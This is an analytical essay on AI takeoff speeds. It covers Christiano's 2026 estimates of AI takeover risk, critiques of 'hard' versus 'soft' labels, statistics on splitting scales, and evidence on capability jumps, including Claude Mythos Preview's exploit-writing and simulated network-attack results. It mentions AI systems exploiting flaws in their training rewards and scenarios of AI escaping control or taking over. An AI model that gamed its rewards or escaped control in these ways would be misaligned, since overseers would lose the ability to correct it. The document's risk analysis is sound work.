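The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, expect more gradual change than Christiano does. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. It distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations come to rely on those products. Better methods can appear every few months, but a hospital or a bank takes much longer to adopt them because it has to learn where a system fails, reorganise its work and satisfy regulators. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work around it.

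If change is gradual, reaching a new level of ability has no sudden consequences. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold has particular significance, that AGI will have "no immediate impact on the world", and that even a long-term economic transformation is uncertain. They reject the analogy between AGI and nuclear weapons and blame it for wrong predictions and harmful policy advice. Christiano treated the bomb as an exception to the usual pattern of technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that it is a useful guide to AI policy.

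Their preferred policy is resilience, meaning a society's ability to cope with and recover from harm of any kind. This follows fairly directly from slow adoption. When organisations take up AI over decades, failures appear in one industry at a time, and people can repair each before the next industry depends on the same system. There is no deadline for getting everything right. A government can then favour measures useful in many possible futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks. It can also strengthen the likely targets of attacks, as email providers do when they filter out fraudulent messages, without having to make every AI model refuse to write one.

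Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. If only a few companies control it, one failure or theft can affect everybody, and fewer outsiders have experience defending against it. A planner who expects a hard takeoff would accept those risks, because every additional developer adds another chance of disaster. The same restriction can therefore seem reckless or prudent depending on how much time people will have to adapt.

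This reasoning is weak for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A hospital may need ten years to trust a new model, but the company that trained it can use it for AI research the same day. If the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up its own development inside a laboratory, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection. Electricity is a poor precedent for this danger because dynamos could not design better versions of themselves.

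Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved closer to their critics. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree, mainly about whether strong AGI is near.

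### Christiano's position in November 2026

Christiano now thinks AI may take over or disempower humanity very soon. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he speaks about these matters as a private citizen. On 16 November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that this hypothetical future risk had become "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". He put the chance over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

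He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. His 10% figure assumes that developers may take precautions, and he said the risk would be significantly higher if they went at full speed without any. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) puts his three-year figure at close to 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. A week before the interview, he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and called takeover a high risk within three years.

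In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that his view changed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. His main short-term worry is that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI research, which increases both the amount and quality of labour going into the next system.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds Christiano's current picture remarkably close, apart from the timing, to one he might have drawn ten years ago. The 2018 argument said that weaker AI would speed up research before stronger AI did, and Christiano now describes the same process. He has not said that a single insight or a hidden threshold will cause the speedup, so he does not seem to have converted to Yudkowsky's side.

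His forecast is hard to reconcile with his old test. For world output to double in four years, it must grow by about 19% a year, and it has been growing much more slowly than that. If superintelligence arrives within a year and soon causes output to double annually, no four-year doubling will have come first. The takeoff will then have been fast by his own definition, even if each AI system was only somewhat better than the last. "Gradual" describes the size of the steps, not how quickly they follow one another, so a gradual process can be over in months.

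Gradual change can still be dangerous. Christiano fears that people will lose control at some point during a rapid sequence of improvements, and that risk assessment and governance at AI companies are too immature to recognise the warning signs. He expects better grading of AI behaviour, and fixes for systems that exploit flaws in their training rewards, to help with the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. Experiments on existing systems are a main advantage of the gradual view, but they have so far achieved less than he would need.

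The presence of many developers has also made it harder to slow down. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a company sees alarming behaviour halfway through an intelligence explosion and stops, a rival state that has stolen its model or methods can continue, so stopping may achieve little except to lose the lead. A later slowdown therefore depends on better security.

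Constantin thinks that fixing security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share his view, but considers a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. A competitor outside the agreement could use the time to catch up, though it would do so more slowly to the extent that it depends on copying the leaders' discoveries.

This is a more urgent programme than many people drew from *Takeoff speeds*, though it still relies on people being able to change course partway through the transition. Yudkowsky's strategy was to have the answer before the decisive moment, whereas Christiano's is to keep the ability to slow down while looking for it. Even then, Christiano sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

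Planners also have to allow for Christiano being wrong about the date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 may allow, and any plan that assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Better security at the laboratories comes closer than most measures to meeting both requirements. The work could take most of the year that Christiano fears is left, but it would still be useful if progress turned out to be slower.

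## The case for more than two categories

Christiano currently forecasts a speedup that has no single decisive leap but could still bring superintelligence within a year. This is difficult to classify as either a hard or a soft takeoff. People who want more than two categories think "hard or soft?" combines several questions, so anyone who answers it has to give the same answer to all of them.

### What people mean by takeoff

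Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because when he asked people who argued for a slow or fast takeoff what they meant, their answers often surprised him. He lists about a dozen definitions, which measure different things. Bostrom's is about clock time, Christiano's is about economic growth, and Hanson's is about the gap between the leading project and the rest.

Tobias Baumann proposes tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. This measure doesn't require a date on which AI became "human-level". Baumann doubts there will be such a date, because AI will probably surpass people in some fields and not in others. Besides calendar time, he allows for economic time, which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, and political time, which adjusts for how fast society is changing. A takeoff lasting five calendar years could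 be long in economic time if output doubled repeatedly, but short in political time if legislatures did little during those years.

Other entries concern prediction. On the "event horizon" view, present models of progress stop working after a certain point. The futurist Ray Kurzweil instead expects smooth exponential curves that people can project far ahead. Barnett's own term, "continuous takeoff", also relies on extrapolating from the past. But he notes that technology advanced much faster from 1800 to 1900 than from 1700 to 1800, so someone extrapolating in 1800 would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Whether a change counts as continuous therefore depends partly on which period people extrapolate from.

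Barnett also lists "no takeoff", the belief that economic growth will never reach a very high rate, perhaps 30% a year, after AI is developed. A person can hold this view and still expect superintelligence, because it is a claim about the economy. It fits neither the hard nor the soft category.

### How "slow" came to mean "maybe faster than fast"

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the most confusing of these labels. Its author had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, but Christiano had used the word to mean smooth progress. A smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because AI contributes to AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff developers make little serious use of AI in their research until near the end. A policymaker who hears "slow" will probably relax, even if the forecaster who used the word expects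 less time than a believer in "fast" takeoff does.

The author proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A commenter on the essay replied that a smooth takeoff can also be very short. Suppose larger training runs are enough to reach superintelligence, and that the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, while superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Progress is smooth, but developers might scale up training by that factor of about three in a year. If nobody can afford to train either system for decades, this short, smooth takeoff is also decades away.

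The same commenter separated six questions:

- How long is it from the first transformative AI to AI that is superhuman in general?
- How long is it from large effects on the world to very superhuman AI?
- Can AI get there by improving software alone, or does it also need more chips and energy?
- Does progress come from many small innovations or a few big ones?
- Can people predict it?
- Can developers build models at every level of ability in between?

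The commenter accepted that the answers are correlated. If the first period is very short, for example, the economy has little time to react before AI becomes superhuman. This correlation is the best argument for keeping a single pair, since one word would be enough if the answers always went together, but the training example is a case where they don't.

Another commenter argued that one bit of information is far too little to describe a takeoff, and that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter suggested naming a start, an end and a length of time instead. They cared most about the period from "wakeup", when senior people in government first take coming AGI seriously, to the first group of AI systems that could take over the world if they tried. Both ends are vague, but governments could take unprecedented action on the risk during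 this period, so its length matters to anyone planning for such action.

### Cotra's years of progress per year

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has proposed a measure that reveals a different disagreement, about what happens after AGI arrives. People used to argue about whether AGI was a century away or perhaps only twenty years, but now even many sceptics of extinction risk expect it within ten years. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many of these sceptics expect AGI very soon but think AI will then take a very long time to transform the physical world.

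Her baseline is the average pace of discovery and improvement over roughly the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the baseline pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

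On the fast view, AI first spends some months improving its own software while physical technology changes little. The resulting superintelligence then needs only days, weeks or months to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines have taken over physical work too, including chipmaking. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with automation making science modestly faster or only preventing a slowdown.

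These views lead to very different answers to practical questions. Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of another's. At one year of progress per calendar year, the leader's weapons technology is half a year ahead. At ten years per year it is five years ahead, and at 400 it is two centuries ahead. Someone who expects the slowest rate can reasonably think the race matters little, while someone who expects the fastest will think the winner could impose its will on everyone. The case for slowing down also depends on the expected rate. Cotra would welcome a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives, but a sceptic doesn't expect either to come early.

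Cotra also specifies where takeoff starts, which removes some confusion about AGI. People who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a weaker system, so the takeoff they predict looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

Cotra's measure shares a weakness with Christiano's test in world output. If the fast view is right, physical technology barely advances while AI improves itself, so her figure would stay near one during the months when a government most needed a warning. The measure is also an average over sample fields that don't include biology, so it could miss the rapid progress needed for a plague designed by AI, one of Cotra's own examples of how people could lose everything. Her measure works best for finding out what two people disagree about, and a planner would want other measurements to watch for danger.

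### What a split throws away

Statisticians have worked out what it costs to divide a scale in two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together in a straight line. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considered what happens to it if a researcher replaces one quantity with "high" and "low". For quantities that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the split multiplies the correlation by

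h ÷ √(p(1 − p))

where *p* is the share of cases on one side of the cut and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. At the median, this is 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.80. The share of variation that the split quantity explains depends on the square of the correlation, so it falls to about 64% of its earlier value. That is roughly like discarding 36% of the sample.

The loss was slightly larger in Cohen's worked examples. A study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. After a median split the chance falls to 57%, the same as for a study of 50 people using the full scale, so the split in effect discards the data from 30 people. Uneven splits lose more. If the "high" group contains only about the top sixth of cases, the loss is equivalent to about 55% of the sample. People often reserve a label such as "hard takeoff" for an extreme, and such a label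 gives very little information about the cases it excludes.

Adding a third category recovers much of the efficiency lost by splitting a variable in two. To explain the link between income and voting to readers who don't know regression, Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, compared the average outcome in the top group with the average in the bottom group and left out the middle. For a normally distributed quantity, this keeps 81% of the efficiency of a full regression, compared with 63% for a split into two halves. It works because the relationship is a straight line, and the cases at the ends provide the most information about its slope. Gelman and Park advise against their method where the relationship may be different in the middle.

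People tend to split a scale in two even when they can see all of it. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) reports six studies with 1,851 participants in all. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, 605 people in one study were randomly assigned a topic and saw 17 claims about it, such as that a medicine makes hunger twice as likely, or four times less likely. They then chose a rating to sum up the evidence. Their ratings followed the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, which the psychologists call an imbalance score, whether the claims were strong or weak. The first claim they saw also influenced them.

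Counting in this way can reverse a conclusion. If three equally good reports find that a medicine doubles the chance of hunger and two find that it cuts the chance to a quarter, the count suggests that it causes hunger. Multiplying the effects gives 2 × 2 × 2 × ¼ × ¼ = ½, so on average the reports suggest that it reduces hunger.

Fisher and Keil found the same habit when people read bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, compared menu prices, or judged which factories emitted more carbon dioxide. They suspect it is an efficient shortcut for handling a lot of information. The experiments give some reason to expect the habit in the takeoff debate, but they can't show that it explains the debate, because the participants were not judging AI.

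### How the best plan can come last

A mistake about categories matters most when it changes a decision. Suppose an agency must choose among three plans for AI. Plan A prepares for a sudden emergency, plan B slowly builds new institutions, and plan C trains existing institutions to act within months. The agency thinks takeoff has a 20% chance of lasting under three months, a 60% chance of lasting three months to three years, and a 20% chance of lasting longer. The numbers are invented, and each plan's value is on a scale from 0 to 10.

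| Plan | Under 3 months (20%) | 3 months to 3 years (60%) | Over 3 years (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 10 | 3.2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 3 | 6.0 |

Plan C is clearly the best. But if the agency considers only the two extremes and gives each a 50% chance, plan C ranks last, with a value of 3 compared with 5 each for plans A and B. The agency's staff might then argue for years about A and B, which are equally good, without anyone proposing C.

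If the two extreme cases are equally likely, plan C is the best choice whenever the middle case has more than a 25% chance. Below that, the agency could ignore the middle case without doing any harm.

The agency can use two categories without making the error, which arises only when it lets the most extreme takeoff represent a whole category. Suppose it divides takeoffs at one year, puts half of the middle case on each side, and values every plan at its average within each category. Plan C is still worth 6.0, and plans A and B are still worth 3.2. The error is easy to make in arguments about AI because an overnight takeover and a century of slow adoption are both simpler to picture than eighteen confusing months.

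### When two categories are enough

In *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) examined whether researchers have good reasons to split continuous data into two categories. They asked 66 researchers who had published work using such splits why they had done it, and asked 53 authors from a leading methods journal when a split might perform better. They then tested many of the answers in simulations. The full scale did better in most circumstances. In some specific situations the split did as well or better, but never by much.

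A two-way split is sound if the cases fall into two clusters, if the mechanism has a tipping point, or if someone faces a yes-or-no choice and knows the decision threshold.

A claim that data fall into distinct groups needs evidence, and splitting a scale at its median doesn't provide it, because the split produces two groups whether or not they exist. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) give the example of asking people how many cigarettes they smoke a day. Many answer zero and the rest give a range of numbers, so "smoker" and "non-smoker" describe two real groups, although the labels don't distinguish someone who smokes two cigarettes from someone who smokes forty. Where the groups are less obvious, MacCallum and colleagues want researchers to test for them with methods designed for the purpose.

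Even those tests can mislead. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether conditions such as autism, ADHD and language impairment are separate categories or the far ends of continuous traits. The studies of ADHD and language impairment mostly supported continuous traits, while most studies of autism reported a category. Many of the studies that found a category had recruited patients and healthy people separately and then combined the two groups, which leaves out many people in the middle of the range. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated a purely continuous trait and sampled it this way, the tests consistently found a category that wasn't there.

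It would be easy to make the same error about AI takeoff. No takeoff has happened, so nobody can check whether the speeds of real ones cluster. The best-known scenarios include some very fast takeoffs and some very slow ones, but that may only reflect which scenarios people like to write.

With a tipping point, the outcome changes abruptly, but the cases can be spread evenly along the scale. Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, accepts a split only if a quantity is highly skewed or its relation to something else is nonlinear. Cohen also allows that a split can raise a correlation when the relationship is a step, though he thinks it is far better to use the whole scale and model the step directly.

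Yudkowsky and Soares's example of nuclear fission shows why the scale remains useful. The two-way split captures the most important fact, whether the reaction grows or dies out. But at an average of 1.02 new neutrons per neutron, the reaction grows about 19,000 times as much over a thousand generations as it does at 1.01. An engineer who knew only that both averages were above 1 would not know how much time there was to intervene.

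The third condition can hold even if everything about the system is gradual. Suppose an operator will launch a rocket only if the chance of failure is below 1%. Once engineers have established that it is well below 1%, the launch decision is the same whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.3%. The split is sound because the operator has already settled the threshold. But if the chance is 3%, a second operator who accepts 5% can't tell from a rating of "unsafe", based on the first operator's threshold, that the risk is acceptable to them. People with different thresholds need the number, which each of them can then turn into a yes or a no.

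### The supposed camps of ethics and safety

People who argue about AI also sort one another into two camps. The most familiar division is between AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions and mistreated workers, and AI safety, which focuses on the risk of losing control of powerful systems. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work on the harms of AI criticised the letter for drawing attention to speculative risks and away from damage the industry was already doing.

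Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the division between AI safety and AI ethics a false binary, although they describe several real differences between the two camps. The largest is probably how likely they consider AI that nobody can control. People in AI safety generally think such systems will eventually be possible, while people in AI ethics consider them very unlikely in the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how urgent each camp considers the problem and how far it trusts the other's motives, among other things. Their values also tend to differ, with AI safety trying to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics giving priority to those who already carry most of the burden.

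The two camps describe individuals badly. Bristow and colleagues list nine further issues on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are a serious risk. Even if each issue had only two possible answers, the two stereotypes would cover only two of 512 combinations. Open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and people who want to accelerate AI fit neither stereotype. The camps also overlap, since both support many of the same policies and think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously enough.

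The case against the two camps is plausible but incomplete when judged by whether opinions cluster. Bristow and colleagues argue from published statements rather than a survey, and they accept that views on the nine issues may correlate with the divide. They say they know of no comprehensive map of opinion. A good survey would have to avoid the error that Toffalini and colleagues found in autism research. Recruiting half the sample at a conference on fairness and half at a workshop on existential risk would produce two camps almost automatically, and a quarrel over an open letter selects people in much the same way.

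Believing in the split can also make it more accurate. Bristow and colleagues draw on research into political conflict, which finds that sorting people into exclusive groups makes stereotyping easier and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side on some point carries weight because it is unexpected. Their suggestions include giving different departments responsibility for different harms and testing disputed claims, such as whether the two sets of concerns compete for money and attention.

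It also finds a hidden binary in the word "alignment", which suggests bringing two well-defined things into line. But people's wishes conflict, and their stated preferences can differ from their interests. A system may also be aligned in one context but not in another. A yes-or-no label leaves out whose wishes count and where the system was tested.

### What more categories cost

More categories also take more time and attention. If a committee accepts the six questions about takeoff and allows three answers to each, it has 729 combinations to consider. It can't estimate a probability for every one, so its members will probably fall back on a few familiar scenarios. More categories also make agreement harder. Two governments might both sign a statement that takeoff could be fast, but fail to agree on when it starts, when it ends and how to measure the time between. A choice of several measures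 also lets each side pick the one that suits it, since the same progress can look smooth on one scale and abrupt on another.

Short labels have practical advantages that their critics concede. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* accepts "continuous" and "discontinuous" as alternatives but doubts that people will keep using such long words. It also treats slow and fast as the two ends of a scale, so that people can call one takeoff slower than another. On this account, the words do little harm unless people treat them as separate categories.

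MacCallum and colleagues are less willing to accept simplicity as a reason for splitting a scale. In their example, 50 people show a correlation of 0.30, which is statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.03). After a median split, the result is no longer significant (*p* = 0.15). Either result takes one line to report, so the reader gains nothing from the split. This argument is convincing for a statistical analysis, where a computer can handle the full scale as easily as two categories, but weaker for a treaty or a ministerial briefing, where people have to remember the categories and act on them.

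The number of categories worth having depends on how people will use them. In the three-plan example, adding the middle case raised the value of the agency's choice from 3.2 to 6.0, so it was worth up to 2.8 points of effort. Splitting the middle case again at one year would add nothing unless some plan did better on one side of that line than the other. An agency can therefore use many measurements in its analysis and present only the distinctions that would change its choice. Sometimes better labels are enough. One commenter suggested "days-long", "months-long", "years-long" and "decades-long" takeoff, which are almost as short as "fast" and "slow" and much harder to misunderstand.

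## Have AI capabilities advanced in jumps?

A jump is a single advance far above the earlier trend, and whether AI has made one depends partly on what people measure. Suppose a model must get ten steps in a row right to complete a task, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. Its completion rate rises to 35% at 90% accuracy per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. If the task has a hundred steps, the completion rate is practically zero at 80% or 90% accuracy per step, 0.6% at 95%, and 37% at 99%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a jump to someone who tests only the long task.

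### Emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to a dispute in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that large language models had "emergent abilities" that smaller models lacked. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models below a certain size scored near zero, and larger ones did much better. This worried people who study AI risk, because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

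In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that the scoring produced most of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition models appear to jump in ability by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

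Usefulness still jumped, because an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. The Stanford reply matters more for predicting such jumps. Researchers who had tracked partial credit could have seen the ability coming, but only if they knew beforehand which ability to track and how to break it into parts.

### A scale without equal intervals

In 2026 critics went further and argued that AI capability has no scale with equal intervals. A thermometer has such a scale, since the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. Without equal intervals, nobody can say that one model was a bigger advance than another, or that progress has sped up.

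The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale by the research group Epoch AI that merges many benchmark scores into one number per model, shows the difficulty. It rests on a formula of this kind:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above. Going from 50% to 88% is therefore twice as large a gain in capability as going from 27% to 50%. This ratio depends on the shape of the curve, and with one standard lopsided curve instead, the larger gain would be only 1.4 times the smaller.

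METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, that one update added more (426) than all earlier progress combined (293). Measured in doublings, it added 1.3, compared with 8.2 for the increase from one minute to 293. The record looks explosive if a ten-hour task counts as twice as hard as a five-hour task, and steady if it counts as one step harder.

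Some facts about progress don't depend on the scale used for test scores, such as whether a model has ever completed a particular task. Similarly, if a rival matches a model's score four weeks later, the lead was four weeks on any scale. Estimates of how many months a model is "ahead of trend" are less reliable, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

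Other technologies give a rough idea of how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured a jump by how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

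The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen contained one of at least a century, though many of these came from patchy data. In twelve trends, a jump of a century or more clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the past trend. Ten events caused these jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each, from the Pyramid of Djoser to the atomic bomb.

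The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual change can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Speed and range had each improved gradually, but the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped once aircraft had enough range. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, and adds that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. This supports Yudkowsky's view that smooth progress can have abrupt effects, but it also suggests that people can sometimes predict those effects.

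The results depend heavily on the choice of measure and the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if growth in ship size was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic, which fits the earlier warships better. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had 4.6 jumps on average, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. A single AI benchmark is closer to a product feature than to the overall value of AI, so jumps should be more common on benchmarks than in AI's contribution to the economy.

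The researchers chose trends in which they suspected jumps, so a third is an upper bound for similar technologies. They also relied on their own judgement about which jumps were clear. Two of the trends concerned AI, the ratings of chess programs and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years' progress. This is only weakly reassuring, because a company that gets one year ahead of its rivals in AI could have an enormous advantage, and this method would not count a lead that small as a jump.

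Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had such a change, and in fourteen of them one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI should make people expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the earlier trend.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, to each of four measures of AI capabilities. The measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Because a more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely, the paper judges the curves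 by how well they predict later data. It fits each curve to the data up to a given date, checks its forecasts for the next six months, then moves the date forward and repeats the process.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, two separate straight lines predicted performance best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. In this fit, they started with a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

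Epoch AI warns that reasoning models are not perfectly distinct from other models. Over the same few months, companies also let models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. All of these come in degrees. The two-way split therefore does little to explain why things changed, although it describes the timing well. On any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't establish whether the change was a sharp break or a quick bend.

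WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a modest speed-up. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones during training. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

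Another explanation, from critics of the scales, is that a change in the tests could make a constant rate of improvement look like acceleration. From 2024 onwards researchers released many new benchmarks on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and by one estimate these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. METR's tasks also change, from very short software actions to longer jobs, and measured progress speeds up at about that point. The index's formula is meant to correct for differences in sharpness, but it does so properly only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Because the three measures may share a flaw, they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be, though still better than one.

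### Claude Mythos Preview

The most disputed jump came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave the model only to selected partners at first, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the linear trend of the company's earlier models. That trend rises about 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

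Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the same line and within its margin of error. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it did not move the frontier, and nine days gave Mythos Preview little chance to help build it. The result therefore doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was a fluke, but it does show that whatever produced the jump had not yet reached Anthropic's other models.

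Outside estimates vary widely. *How good is Mythos?* (May 2026) points out that Anthropic's chart contains only Anthropic's models, so a model could look like a leap when the company was partly catching up with rivals. The essay compares Mythos Preview with all companies' models and puts it one or two months ahead in general ability and less than a month ahead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) puts it seven months ahead in cybersecurity, mainly in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known weakness.

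| Estimate | Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, as read in *How good is Mythos?* | General, Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General, all companies | 1 to 2 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity tests, pooled | 0.75 (2.6 at the high end) |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index | 7 (range 3 to 13) |

The two ranges for cybersecurity don't overlap, partly because testers had two versions of the model. The early one was about as good at these tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the one that partners received in April was much stronger. The tests also differed. The May essay's best evidence against a jump was CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that these scores are close to the practical maximum, because CyberGym's instructions are unclear and models may lose credit for exploiting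 the wrong flaw. If so, two models of very different strength would get similar scores. Epoch AI could also use harder tests that came out later, and on these the gap was large.

Epoch AI therefore has the better estimate for exploits, though its range of 3 to 13 months is wide. The estimate is consistent with the May essay's finding that the general jump was small, because a model can be far ahead of the trend in one field and close to it overall. A single label such as "a leap in capabilities" hides that difference.

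Some advances looked sudden because the tasks had many steps. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, but Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. The number of complete attacks rose from zero to three, while the number of steps completed in the best attempt rose from 28 to 32. Complete attacks matter more to a company whose network is under attack, but the step count is more useful for foreseeing them.

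The effects of AI can also jump when its abilities have not. After Mythos Preview appeared, the number of serious software weaknesses reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that AI tools had already checked repeatedly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding weaknesses probably lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. The people who had to repair the flaws faced a sudden increase in work whether or not the model's abilities had jumped.

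### The record in November 2026

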